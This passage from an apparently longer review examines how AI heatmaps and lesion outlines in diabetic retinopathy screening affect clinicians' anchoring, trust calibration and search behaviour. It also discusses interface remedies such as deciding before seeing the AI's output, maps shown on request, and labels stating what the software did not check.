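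The eye-tracking data explain only a little of the drop in detection. When readers used AI to view cancers the AI had missed, they fixated 0.44 times per second, down from 0.47 (p = 0.03). Over half a minute, that is about 13 fixations instead of 14. One fewer fixation seems unlikely to halve the number of cancers found. Some readers may have looked at the cancer and dismissed it because nothing marked it.

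Clinicians sometimes catch lesions that the AI leaves unmarked. In Senoner's chest X-ray experiment, the AI detected five of the seven lesions (71.4%), while the radiologists averaged 90.4% both with and without heatmaps. Even if they accepted every lesion the AI found, they must have caught the two it missed about two thirds of the time. But they also raised many false alarms. Readers who are determined to miss nothing may be less easily reassured by an unmarked image, though two X-rays are very little evidence.

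In DR screening, the same could happen when the AI highlights nothing in a diseased eye, or when it marks one lesion but not a more serious one. But the danger depends partly on how the clinician searches, and ophthalmologists search retinal images differently from how radiologists search breast images.

Researchers at Deakin University in Australia tracked the eyes of 15 optometrists and eight ophthalmologists as they graded 40 fundus photographs without AI (Eye on Optics, *DR graders' eye movements reveal prowess*, 2025). The most common path in correct readings began at the macula, went around the upper vessels and then the lower ones, and ended at the optic disc, with little repetition. The most common path in incorrect readings began on the side nearest the nose and moved outwards. The researchers suggest that a search based on anatomy works better than one that follows whatever stands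 out.

If a highlight draws the clinician straight to one dot, it may replace the methodical path with the kind of search that accompanied wrong grades. This is only a hypothesis. The study found an association, and the photographs themselves could have caused it, because an eye with several striking lesions attracts the gaze and is also harder to grade exactly. Any mismatch with the recorded grade counted as an error, and clinicians disagreed mostly about severity while detecting referable disease at high rates. The optometrists also looked at more places and for longer than the ophthalmologists without being more accurate, so spending more time on a photograph does not necessarily mean searching it better. Repeating the experiment with highlights on half of the photographs, and with some highlights omitting a lesion, would show whether graders abandon the methodical path and what they then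 miss.

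## Do highlights make clinicians trust the AI, and should they?

An ophthalmologist's trust in the AI probably affects how far she searches beyond a highlight. Developers often claim that explanation maps build trust, and clinicians sometimes report more trust when they see one. But researchers use "trust" for at least four different measurements, and a map can raise one while another falls.

| Measurement | How researchers obtain it | What a high value means |
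|---|---|---|
| Liking the map | Clinicians rate how relevant the highlighted area is | The highlight is where the clinician expects it to be |
| Stated trust | Clinicians answer a question such as "Do you trust the AI assistance?" | The clinician says that she trusts the system |
| Confidence | Clinicians rate how sure they are of their own diagnosis | The clinician feels sure, rightly or wrongly |
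| Following the advice | Researchers count how often the clinician's diagnosis matches the AI's | The clinician agrees with the AI, because of its advice or independently |

Stated trust, confidence, following the AI's advice and ratings of the map can each be just as high when the AI is wrong, so none of them shows by itself that the AI deserves trust. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), a study of skin images with lay users, argues that the goal should be calibrated trust, which rises and falls with what the system can actually do, rather than more trust. To check calibration, researchers have to compare cases where the AI is right with cases where it is wrong. They can do this for stated trust, confidence and following if they record them for each image. Following matters most to the patient because it affects the diagnosis. Ratings of the map are the least informative because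 the clinician is judging a picture rather than the AI's answer.

Even the questions about stated trust differ between studies. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) lists some about whether users trust an AI to grade injuries correctly and others only about whether they trust AI. Some studies measured enthusiasm for AI or a general tendency to trust machines, and a clinician could score highly on either before seeing any maps.

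Clinicians' stated trust in AI is also a poor guide to how much they rely on it. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), a study of sleep medicine, cites work by Gaube and colleagues on clinicians who voice scepticism about AI advice but rely on it anyway. By contrast, the optometrists tested by Carmichael and colleagues said they trusted the AI more when they saw coloured overlays (p = 0.029), but they agreed with its diagnosis less often, in 227 of 300 readings, down from 257 without the overlays. Confidence is not a reliable guide either. The more experienced optometrists in that study were more confident, but their diagnoses did not match the reference significantly more often.

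### Which maps do clinicians like?

In two studies, clinicians rated explanation maps on OCT scans, which are cross-sectional images of the retina. In *Quantitative and Qualitative Evaluation of Explainable Deep Learning Methods for Ophthalmic Diagnosis* (2020), Singh, Balaji and colleagues trained a network to recognise drusen, diabetic swelling of the macula, and abnormal vessels growing from beneath the retina. They used 13 methods to compute maps for 20 scans of each condition. Ten ophthalmologists and four optometrists rated the maps from 0 (no relevance) to 5 (fully relevant).

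| Method | Median rating |
|---|---|
| Deep Taylor | 3.85 |
| Guided backpropagation | 3.29 |
| SHAP (two versions) | 3.26 and 3.23 |
| Integrated gradients | 2.50 |
| SmoothGrad | 2.47 |
| Plain gradients | 2.44 |
| Occlusion | 1.71 |

Deep Taylor works backwards through the network, dividing each unit's output among the units that fed into it. Clinicians preferred it because it covered more of the diseased area, although they noticed that it mainly traced boundaries. Occlusion, which they rated lowest, hides one 64-pixel square at a time and records how the output changes, much like the deletion test for faithfulness. Its blocks are probably too coarse to look like a lesion, but its low rating shows that clinicians' preferences have little to do with how directly a method tests the network.

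The medians show which maps clinicians preferred but not how much they liked any of them, so Deep Taylor's 3.85 does not mean that clinicians thought its maps were good. Singh and colleagues subtracted each clinician's average from that clinician's ratings and then rescaled the results. A clinician who gave most maps a 1 and the best ones a 2 would therefore end up with the same scores as one who gave most a 4 and the best a 5.

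Clinicians may have preferred Deep Taylor partly because of how the maps were displayed. Deep Taylor shows only evidence for disease, while several other methods also show evidence against it in blue. The researchers kept this blue noise so they could compare the original outputs, but some clinicians found it distracting. Integrated gradients might have scored better without it. The clinicians also agreed only moderately with each other, with most pairwise correlations around 0.5.

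After the ratings, 11 of the 14 clinicians said they would prefer an explainable system in their practice. This shows that they want explanations, but it is little evidence of whether they would trust the AI at the right times, because the AI was rarely wrong. The network classified 993 of 1,000 test scans correctly, and at that rate a set of 60 scans would usually contain one error or none.

In *Clinician-Centered Evaluation Framework for Explainable AI Heatmaps in OCT-Based Retinal Disease Classification*, 21 ophthalmologists, from residents to retina specialists, rated three maps for each of ten scans. They used a scale from 0 to 4 to rate how well the highlighted regions agreed with the AI's diagnosis. The researchers' own method, TRAST, had the highest mean score, at 2.49. Grad-CAM++, a refinement of Grad-CAM, scored 1.67, and a map that combines Grad-CAM with a method similar to TRAST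 scored 1.41. The raters did not know that one of the methods was new, so they had no reason to favour it.

TRAST divides the scan into patches and highlights those whose features inside the network differ most from the features of the whole scan. It doesn't use the score for any diagnosis, so scrambling the final layers, which turn these features into a diagnosis, would make the AI's answers useless but leave the map unchanged. The map can show which patches have unusual features, but not why the network's diagnosis was drusen rather than, say, a macular hole. The specialists gave this map their highest ratings for agreement with the diagnosis, even though it does not depend on the diagnosis.

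The researchers describe the ratings as evidence of clinical plausibility, not of how the model works, and warn that a smoother map may simply look more convincing. TRAST was less sharp than Grad-CAM++ but had fewer highlights in places that made no anatomical sense. The researchers also collected answers about trust, which they plan to publish separately.

### What eye clinicians say in interviews

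Interviews can show why clinicians trust some outputs and not others. For *Towards Trustable Intelligent Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Leist, Profitlich and colleagues (2025) had 11 ophthalmologists at a German eye clinic try out a prototype for managing DR and macular degeneration. The prototype outlined layers and fluid on OCT scans, combined the outlines into a 3D view, recommended whether to inject medication into the eye, and forecast the patient's sharpness of vision up to a year ahead.

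The doctors trusted the outlines most, then the 3D view, then the recommendation. They trusted the forecast least, and the most senior doctor compared forecasting to reading coffee grounds. Leist and colleagues attribute this ranking to how far each component's output is from its input. A doctor can lay an outline over the scan and see at once whether it fits, but she cannot check a forecast until the year has passed.

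Distance is a plausible explanation, but the components differed in other ways too. Only about 60% of the recommendations matched the clinics' past decisions on whether to treat, though some mismatches may have arisen because patients postponed treatment. Predicting vision a year ahead is also harder than outlining fluid, and the doctors might have trusted a more accurate forecast more, even at the same distance. The researchers also inferred trust rather than measuring it on a scale. Part of their evidence was that all 11 doctors made up their own minds before looking at the recommendation, which could equally be a sign of good practice.

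Trust in the outlines was fragile. Three doctors lost trust in the 3D view after they found mistakes in it, and one assumed the software would make the same mistake on every scan. After the interviewers explained how the recommendation and forecast worked, four doctors said they trusted the recommendation more. One said it was easier to rely on a system that decides as she does, but such a system will also make some of the same errors she does.

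If Leist and colleagues are right about distance, heatmaps carry a particular risk. A red patch lies on the photograph, like an outline of fluid, so the doctor can check for a lesion under it. But the grade that the patch is meant to explain is much further from the image. A doctor who trusts the heatmap as she would an outline may also trust the grade without checking how the AI reached it. This remains a guess, because nobody in this study saw a heatmap.

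Wysocki, Mak and colleagues (2025) come closer to asking whether trust is deserved in *Translating the machine*, because they included cases where the AI was wrong. They interviewed ten ophthalmic specialists, ten ophthalmic practitioners and seven oncologists about using AI to analyse OCT scans, which might detect eye damage from cancer drugs. When the AI's output matched expert opinion, explanations raised trust. In complex cases where the output was wrong, experienced clinicians correctly lowered their trust when they saw an explanation, while less experienced clinicians gave mixed responses.

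This is the most encouraging result for explanations in this group of studies, because trust moved in the right direction in both situations, at least among experienced clinicians. But the clinicians were answering interview questions about prepared scenarios. Clinicians don't always do what they say, so the same people might still follow a wrong answer in a busy clinic. The optometrists who accepted wrong glaucoma advice more often when it came with a list of explanations were also experienced, though not in the decision they were making.

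### A claim that Grad-CAM raises trust

Many technical papers on DR say that their maps increase clinicians' trust. *DRetNet* (Okuwobi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) offers clinicians' ratings as evidence. Its system grades fundus photographs and produces a Grad-CAM heatmap and a second map of where the network is uncertain. Five ophthalmologists reviewed the system's output on a set of 5,000 photographs and rated its trustworthiness at 4.7 out of 5.

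According to the comment next to that score, it was due to the uncertainty maps. Grad-CAM was credited with a different score, 4.8 for interpretability. The paper's evidence that Grad-CAM affects trust is a statement that clinicians were less confident in the predictions without it, and a rise in "clinical relevance" from 4.0 to 4.8 when it was included. Okuwobi and colleagues define clinical relevance as alignment with clinical expectations, which is closer to plausibility than to trust.

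The paper does not describe the design of the comparison, including whether the same ophthalmologists rated both versions, whether they saw the same photographs, and which version came first. It also gives no measure of uncertainty. Five people who each give one whole-number rating can average 4.6 or 4.8 but not 4.7, so they must have rated the system several times or used fractions.

The paper also claims that Grad-CAM improved sensitivity by 5% and reduced false negatives by 10%. Grad-CAM runs after the network has produced its answer, so it cannot change the network's sensitivity, and the paper describes no experiment comparing ophthalmologists' diagnoses with and without the map. The two figures are also hard to reconcile, because a five-point rise to the reported sensitivity of 92.5% would have reduced missed cases from 12.5% to 7.5%, a drop of 40% rather than 10%.

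The system succeeds in all three cases the paper describes in detail: it finds early microaneurysms, flags a poorly lit image as uncertain, and clears a healthy eye. None of these cases shows what the ophthalmologists did when the grade was wrong. At most, DRetNet is evidence that five ophthalmologists liked the system. It does not establish that Grad-CAM made them trust the system more, or that more trust would have been justified.

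### Why clinicians can like an unfaithful map

A rating measures how plausible a map looks, regardless of what the classifier used. If a dust speck led the AI to call an eye "mild DR" and the eye also has a microaneurysm, a map highlighting the microaneurysm will get a high rating and a map highlighting the dust will get a low one. A developer who chooses between the two by their ratings will choose the map that hides the AI's reliance on dust.

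The OCT studies show how this can happen. Two reviewers cut 12 versions of the maps to three before the 21 ophthalmologists saw any of them, partly by marking down maps that highlighted areas outside the retina. This rule removes artefacts, but it would also remove a map that accurately showed a network relying on the background of the scan. In the earlier study, guided backpropagation ranked second, although Singh and colleagues acknowledge that it acts as an edge detector.

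There is some direct evidence that clinicians trust an AI more when its reasons match their own, though the effect is tiny. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, clinicians and the AI each listed the features that supported a diagnosis. On images where the two diagnoses agreed, clinicians trusted the AI more when the lists overlapped more, but the overlap accounted for less than 1% of the variation in trust (correlation 0.087). There was no such link when clinicians saw no explanation.

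*A Review of Machine Learning Approaches to Eye Disease Detection* concludes that trust should depend on whether explanations have been validated, not on how plausible they look. It recommends that developers report how well the map overlaps with experts' outlines, how it does on a deletion test of faithfulness, and whether it stays stable under small changes to the image. But tests on the map alone cannot show that a clinician's trust is deserved, because even a faithful map can fail to help. In one case, heatmaps correctly showed that a biased chest X-ray model was relying on bones, and some clinicians followed the model anyway.

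### What would show that trust is deserved?

A better test would ask the clinician how likely the AI's grade is to be correct for each photograph. Researchers would then compare her answers on photographs the AI graded correctly with her answers on those it got wrong. Here is an example with invented numbers for an AI that is right 90% of the time.

| | Without the map | With the map |
|---|---|---|
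| Average trust when the AI is right | 80% | 90% |
| Average trust when the AI is wrong | 60% | 80% |
| Gap | 20 points | 10 points |
| Average trust overall | 78% | 89% |

With the map, her overall trust of 89% is almost exactly as high as it should be. But the gap has halved, when a useful map should widen it, so her trust is now a worse guide to which grades to check again. A researcher who looked only at the average would miss this and conclude that the map had corrected her excessive scepticism.

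*Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026) used a small version of this design with images of blood cells. Five medical experts saw the AI's predictions with an uncertainty score, and then an explanation of the uncertainty. They still agreed with wrong predictions in 12 of 30 responses. The explanations made them more confident in correct predictions and less confident in wrong ones that the AI had marked as uncertain. The paper does not report the same improvement for mistakes the AI made with low uncertainty, which are the hardest for clinicians to catch because the uncertainty score doesn't flag them.

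A full test would also include photographs that the AI grades correctly for a bad reason. If the grade is "mild DR" and the highlight is on dust, the ophthalmologist may still agree with the grade because she has found a microaneurysm elsewhere. But she should trust the AI less on the next patient, so researchers would have to measure her trust over a series of photographs. Adding maps from a scrambled network would test whether her trust depends on what a map highlights or only on its presence.

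None of the studies in this section did all this for a retinal AI. A proper test would also need many AI mistakes, and an AI that is right 95% of the time makes only about 50 per 1,000 photographs. For now, an AI's measured error rate on similar patients, photographed with similar cameras, is a better reason to trust it than a convincing map.

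## How can highlights be shown so that they anchor clinicians less?

At Aalborg University Hospital in Denmark, people with diabetes come for a day of tests, and staff take five fundus photographs of each eye. An ophthalmologist has an hour to assess the photographs while the patient waits. Since 2018, the screening software has shown her the ten originals, then the same ten with suspected microaneurysms and haemorrhages outlined in black. The outlines mark lesions but do not explain a grade. Bars at the sides of each processed image are green, yellow or red, depending on how many lesions the software found.

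Bach and colleagues interviewed seven ophthalmologists there for about an hour each and watched three of them work for about four hours each. When all of a patient's images were green, the doctors spent roughly 5 seconds on each image instead of 15. One doctor, who was otherwise critical of the software, said the colours didn't matter to him except when they were all green. He was also unsure what determined the colours.

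The clearest effect on behaviour therefore came from a summary label, in cases where there was nothing to outline. Reading these cases faster may be sensible, since most patients have healthy retinas and doctors can use the time for the others. The green label probably accounts for much of the difference in speed. Healthy photographs might be quicker to read whatever the colour of the bars, but unaided readers in the experiment by Djoumessi and colleagues took slightly longer over healthy eyes than diseased ones.

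The software checks for only two kinds of lesion before labelling an image green. It does not look for glaucoma, or even for the new vessels of proliferative DR, and one doctor recalled that it had labelled an image green despite a large tumour. A doctor who spends only 5 seconds on a green photograph could miss any of these. The ophthalmologists worried that optometrists using the same software outside the hospital might feel falsely reassured by an unmarked image, but they did not express this worry about themselves.

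### Three remedies in one prototype

Bach and colleagues then built a prototype that combined three remedies from research on bias. "Hear the story first" hides the outlines and colours until the doctor has recorded a diagnosis. "Decision justification" asks a doctor who has found an abnormality to write down the reasons. "Consider the opposite" shows the AI's finding to a doctor who has found nothing. What happens after the diagnosis depends on whether the two agree:

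| Doctor finds | AI finds | What the prototype does |
|---|---|---|
| An abnormality | An abnormality | Asks for written reasons, then shows the AI's assessment |
| An abnormality | Nothing | Asks for written reasons, then reports that the AI found nothing |
| Nothing | An abnormality | Shows the AI's finding so that the doctor can reconsider |
| Nothing | Nothing | Shows a banner saying that the AI found no microaneurysms or haemorrhages |

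This design mainly protects against missed lesions, because a doctor who has overlooked a microaneurysm gets a second chance to see it. But if the AI has outlined a harmless patch of pigment, which the doctors said was its most common error, seeing the outline may lead a doctor who was right to change her mind. She doesn't have to justify the change, because the prototype prompts for reasons only before it shows the AI's result.

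Six ophthalmologists, five of whom had taken part in the interviews, tried the prototype. Three could not imagine it making their diagnoses more accurate. The other three expected that it would, but that it would also take more time. One of them, a chief physician, said it would be the best way to work if she had all the time in the world.

Four of the six doctors thought "consider the opposite" would help most in catching missed details, though some felt that the software would be checking up on them. One compared this to a janitor lecturing an executive, because he thought the software wasn't good enough to correct him. Written reasons were unpopular because they took time and repeated what doctors already put in the patient's record. Two doctors relied on the colours for an overview and wanted to keep them. The other four were indifferent, mostly because they ignored the AI or looked at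 it only after the originals. All six thought the remedies could help train beginners.

The study measured these perceptions, not diagnostic accuracy, so it doesn't show whether any of the remedies reduces anchoring. The doctors also saw all three together, so disliking one may have affected their view of the others. Bach and colleagues suggest switching the remedies on periodically rather than for every patient. This would save time but work only if doctors kept their more careful habits in between, which the study didn't test.

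### Deciding before seeing the AI

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested whether delaying the AI's results affects clinicians' diagnoses, though with X-rays of dogs. Nineteen veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 images. Eleven saw the AI's results at once, and eight saw them only after recording provisional diagnoses, which they could then change. The AI gave a percentage for each finding, with a red triangle if it was 60 or more, but did not mark the image itself.

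| | AI shown at once | AI shown after a provisional diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Final diagnoses that matched the AI | 91% | 89% |
| AI-flagged findings that the radiologist also reported | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy, all findings | 91% | 90% |
| Accuracy when the AI was right (clearer findings only) | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong (clearer findings only) | 62% | 66% |
| Images for which the radiologist found the AI useful | 36% | 17% |

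Radiologists who decided first agreed with the AI less often (p = 0.04), as expected if seeing its output immediately anchored the others. In the skin-image study in Nature Medicine, people also relied more on the AI if they saw its explanation before forming an opinion. But agreeing with the AI less often did not clearly improve the radiologists' diagnoses. Those who decided first did slightly worse when the AI was right and slightly better when it was wrong, though the latter difference, four points, is smaller than its standard error.

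The radiologists who decided first changed only 70 of 10,560 diagnoses after seeing the AI's results, or about 5% of those on which they had disagreed with it. Their final accuracy of 90% is therefore close to what they would have achieved alone, while the AI alone reached 94%. They may have avoided anchoring on the AI but stayed too close to their own first answer. The effort of reopening a finished case may also explain why they changed so few diagnoses.

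Clinicians who record a decision before seeing an AI's suggestions may still change it afterward. In *Native Intelligence Emerges from Large-Scale Clinical Practice* (2025), clinicians made a preliminary decision and then saw the suggestions of a retinal AI. When they disagreed with its top suggestion, trainees changed 75.4% of their decisions and experts 42.6%. Among the decisions that clinicians kept, 19.5% were errors that the AI could have corrected, and only 3.5% were cases where they rightly resisted a wrong suggestion. Because these figures cover only one order of events, we can't tell from them whether deciding first reduced over-reliance. But trainees and experts differed under the same order, so order alone doesn't determine how much clinicians follow the AI.

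Fogliato and colleagues also found that deciding first took no longer, with both groups averaging about 190 seconds per image. This may not hold in Aalborg, because the veterinary radiologists had to answer the same 33 questions either way, whereas the Danish doctors save time by hurrying through green images. If the software hid the colours, they would presumably go back to spending 15 seconds on each photograph. Individual radiologists' average times also ranged from about one minute to more than six, so a small difference could have gone unnoticed.

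Anchoring was stronger for findings that were not critical to the animal's health. Radiologists reported 76% of these findings when they saw the AI's flag from the start and 65% when they decided before seeing it. For critical findings, the figures were 67% and 65%. The team made this comparison only after seeing the main results, so it needs confirmation. If the same pattern held for retinal images, a highlight on a lone microaneurysm would anchor clinicians more than one on new vessels on the optic disc.

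### When clinicians are in a hurry

Time also matters because hurried clinicians may lean more on the AI. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, the experts repeated the task with an AI's estimate on the screen. The screen also showed which cells the AI had detected and some example images as an explanation, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the marks. The experts had a 10-second countdown for half of the images in each round.

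The team modelled each final estimate as a weighted average of the expert's own earlier estimate and the AI's. The AI's weight was 0.41 without the countdown and 0.48 with it. If an expert's first estimate was 20% and the AI's was 40%, these weights give a final estimate of about 28% without the countdown and 30% with it. A separate measure of reliance on the AI also rose significantly under time pressure (p = 0.017).

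Giving an independent adviser's estimate a weight near one half is reasonable if the adviser is as good as the expert. But the experts moved towards the AI's estimate even when it was worse than their own, though they moved less far. The weights probably overstate the AI's influence, because an expert who looked at the same image again without AI would sometimes come closer to the true percentage, and so to any AI estimate that was roughly right. The experiment had no group that repeated the task without AI to measure this.

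The team also counted how often experts' estimates crossed 25% tumour cells, a threshold that matters for a DNA test. In 38 of 560 assisted estimates (7%), an expert switched from a correct judgement to a wrong one in line with the AI's advice. The reverse happened in only 29. The AI still reduced the average error over all estimates. The countdown did not make harmful switches more frequent, with 19 in each condition, but the final estimates in those cases were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. With so few cases, this difference is uncertain.

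Harmful changes were much rarer in a trial of AI for diagnosing lung tissue. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that wrong AI advice turned a correct diagnosis into a wrong one in 12 of 5,264 assisted readings (0.2%), compared with 477 improvements. This rate is hard to compare with the one from Rosbach and colleagues because both count harmful changes among all readings, not just those where the AI was wrong. Rosbach and colleagues' AI made substantial errors on about half of the images, so it had many more chances to mislead. Neither trial tested a remedy or used retinal images. Still, if haste does strengthen anchoring, rushed clinics will most need a remedy but will find it hardest to use one that takes time.

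### Maps that stay hidden until the clinician asks

Instead of hiding the map until the clinician has recorded a diagnosis, a product could let her choose whether to see it, most simply with an on/off switch. On a fundus photograph, a red patch can cover the dot it highlights, and turning the map off lets her look underneath. But a switch does little to prevent anchoring if the map is on at the start, because she still knows where the patch was after she turns it off.

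The alternative is to start with the map off and show it on request. Researchers treat this as a cognitive forcing function, which *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) describes as an intervention that makes people think analytically when they make a decision. Other examples are checklists, diagnostic time-outs and making users wait for the AI's answer.

The main evidence comes from an experiment by Buçinca's team with lay people. According to *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024), forcing functions reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, but users gave the lowest ratings to the ones that worked best. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) adds that, with forcing functions, people also relied less on the AI when it was right. As with deciding first, forcing functions may make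 people more independent without making them better at telling good advice from bad.

Hiding only the map until the clinician asks for it also differs from hiding all of the AI's output. If the screen shows "mild DR" at once, that grade can still anchor her, and she may then ask for the map to confirm what she has already accepted. None of the retinal studies described earlier tested maps on request or maps with a switch. A fair test would have to randomize which photographs offer the map. Clinicians would probably ask for it mostly on difficult photographs, so comparing readings with and without a request would make the map look harmful.

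### Saying how sure the AI is

A product can also show how confident the AI is, so that clinicians give weak evidence less weight. The veterinary experiment shows a limit of this approach. All the radiologists could eventually see the AI's exact percentage for each finding, but the red triangle appeared only on findings at 60% or above. The table shows how often they reported findings just below and just above that threshold.

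| AI's confidence | AI shown at once | AI shown after a provisional diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| 55–59%, no triangle | 20% | 25% |
| 60–65%, red triangle | 48% | 40% |
| Difference | 28 points | 15 points |

Radiologists who decided first rarely changed their answers, so their 15-point difference mostly reflects the images. The triangle probably caused the other 13 points. The radiologists treated 59% and 60% as very different even though they could see the percentage.

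Boxes and thresholded heatmaps on a fundus photograph both use a cut-off, so a spot just above it is marked and one just below it is left unmarked, like healthy retina. Making marks fainter where the evidence is weaker might reduce this abrupt difference, but the retinal experiments did not test it. Showing uncertainty about the grade has slightly more support. The bar charts used by Sayres and colleagues seem to have prompted some readers to look again when the AI's scores were divided between grades, but the experiment did not compare bar charts with a single grade, so we can't tell how much showing uncertainty helped.

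### Saying what the AI did not check

Showing uncertainty about a microaneurysm does not warn clinicians about a tumour, so the display would also need to list what the software did not look for. US rules already require such a warning in the labelling of retinal screening software. For example, the FDA's *De Novo Summary (DEN180001)* (2018) states that the screening system IDx-DR detects only DR and that patients should not rely on it for any other disease.

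A warning in the instructions may have little effect when clinicians read images. The Aalborg ophthalmologists knew that their software looked for only a few signs, yet they hurried through green images. A better place for the warning is the label that makes them hurry. Instead of a green bar, the screen could say "No microaneurysms or haemorrhages found. Not checked for new vessels, glaucoma or tumours." The banner in the prototype by Bach and colleagues contains the first half of this message.

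The display could also shade in grey any areas that are too dark or blurred to analyse, so that ophthalmologists don't take a lack of outlines there as evidence of a healthy retina. The doctors at Aalborg found poor photographs that the software had labelled without accounting for their quality. Both ideas are plausible, but the studies described here did not test them on retinal images. Clinicians might also stop reading a sentence that appears on every photograph. A useful experiment would include photographs with an unmarked tumour or signs of glaucoma and count how many clinicians find them with each version of the label.

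### What cleared screening products show

Many clinics that use AI for DR screening may never face these choices, because their product shows no map. According to Retinal Physician, the three systems with FDA clearance are LumineticsCore (formerly IDx-DR), EyeArt and AEYE-DS. Retinal Physician's *FDA approves first AI device to detect diabetic retinopathy* reports that IDx-DR gives one of two results for photographs of sufficient quality: more than mild DR, with an instruction to refer the patient, or a negative result, with a recommendation to screen again in 12 months.

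EyeArt gives somewhat more detail. Innolitics' *K200667 · Eyenuk, Inc. · PIB · Aug 3, 2020 · Ophthalmic* (2020), a copy of the clearance documents, says that the system reports for each eye whether it detected more than mild DR and whether it detected vision-threatening DR. It can also report that the photographs are too poor to grade. The device description mentions no heatmap or lesion outlines. The same documents reproduce the FDA's special controls for this class of software, which require makers to report the accuracy of each output and explain what the device shows the user, but do not require a map.

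IDx-DR was the first device the FDA authorised to give a screening decision without a clinician interpreting the image. An explanation map cannot anchor the diagnosis at that stage, because no clinician makes one. The remedies in this section matter for products like the one in Aalborg, where an ophthalmologist reads every photograph.

If a referral letter included a map, the ophthalmologist receiving the patient might still start her examination at the red patch. She would at least be able to examine the eye itself as well as the photograph.

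The risk is more direct in the model that UK researchers have evaluated for national screening, where the AI reads first. Human graders then review every photograph the AI calls positive, plus a random 10% of the negative ones as a check. Retinal Physician reports that different AI systems called between 23% and 74% of screening visits positive. Out of 1,000 visits, the most selective system would send graders 230 positive cases and 77 negative ones, so 75% of their cases would be positive, compared with 97% for the least selective system. A grader who knows how the programme works can guess the AI's answer before opening the photograph, even if the software hides every mark.

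Graders review the negative cases to find what the AI missed. If they see highlights on the positive photographs and none on the negative ones, they may search the negative ones less carefully, as the Danish doctors did with green images. The check would then be worst at catching the errors it is meant to find. Hiding the maps until the grader has recorded her own grade, and mixing positive and negative photographs without labels, would reduce this risk with little extra effort.
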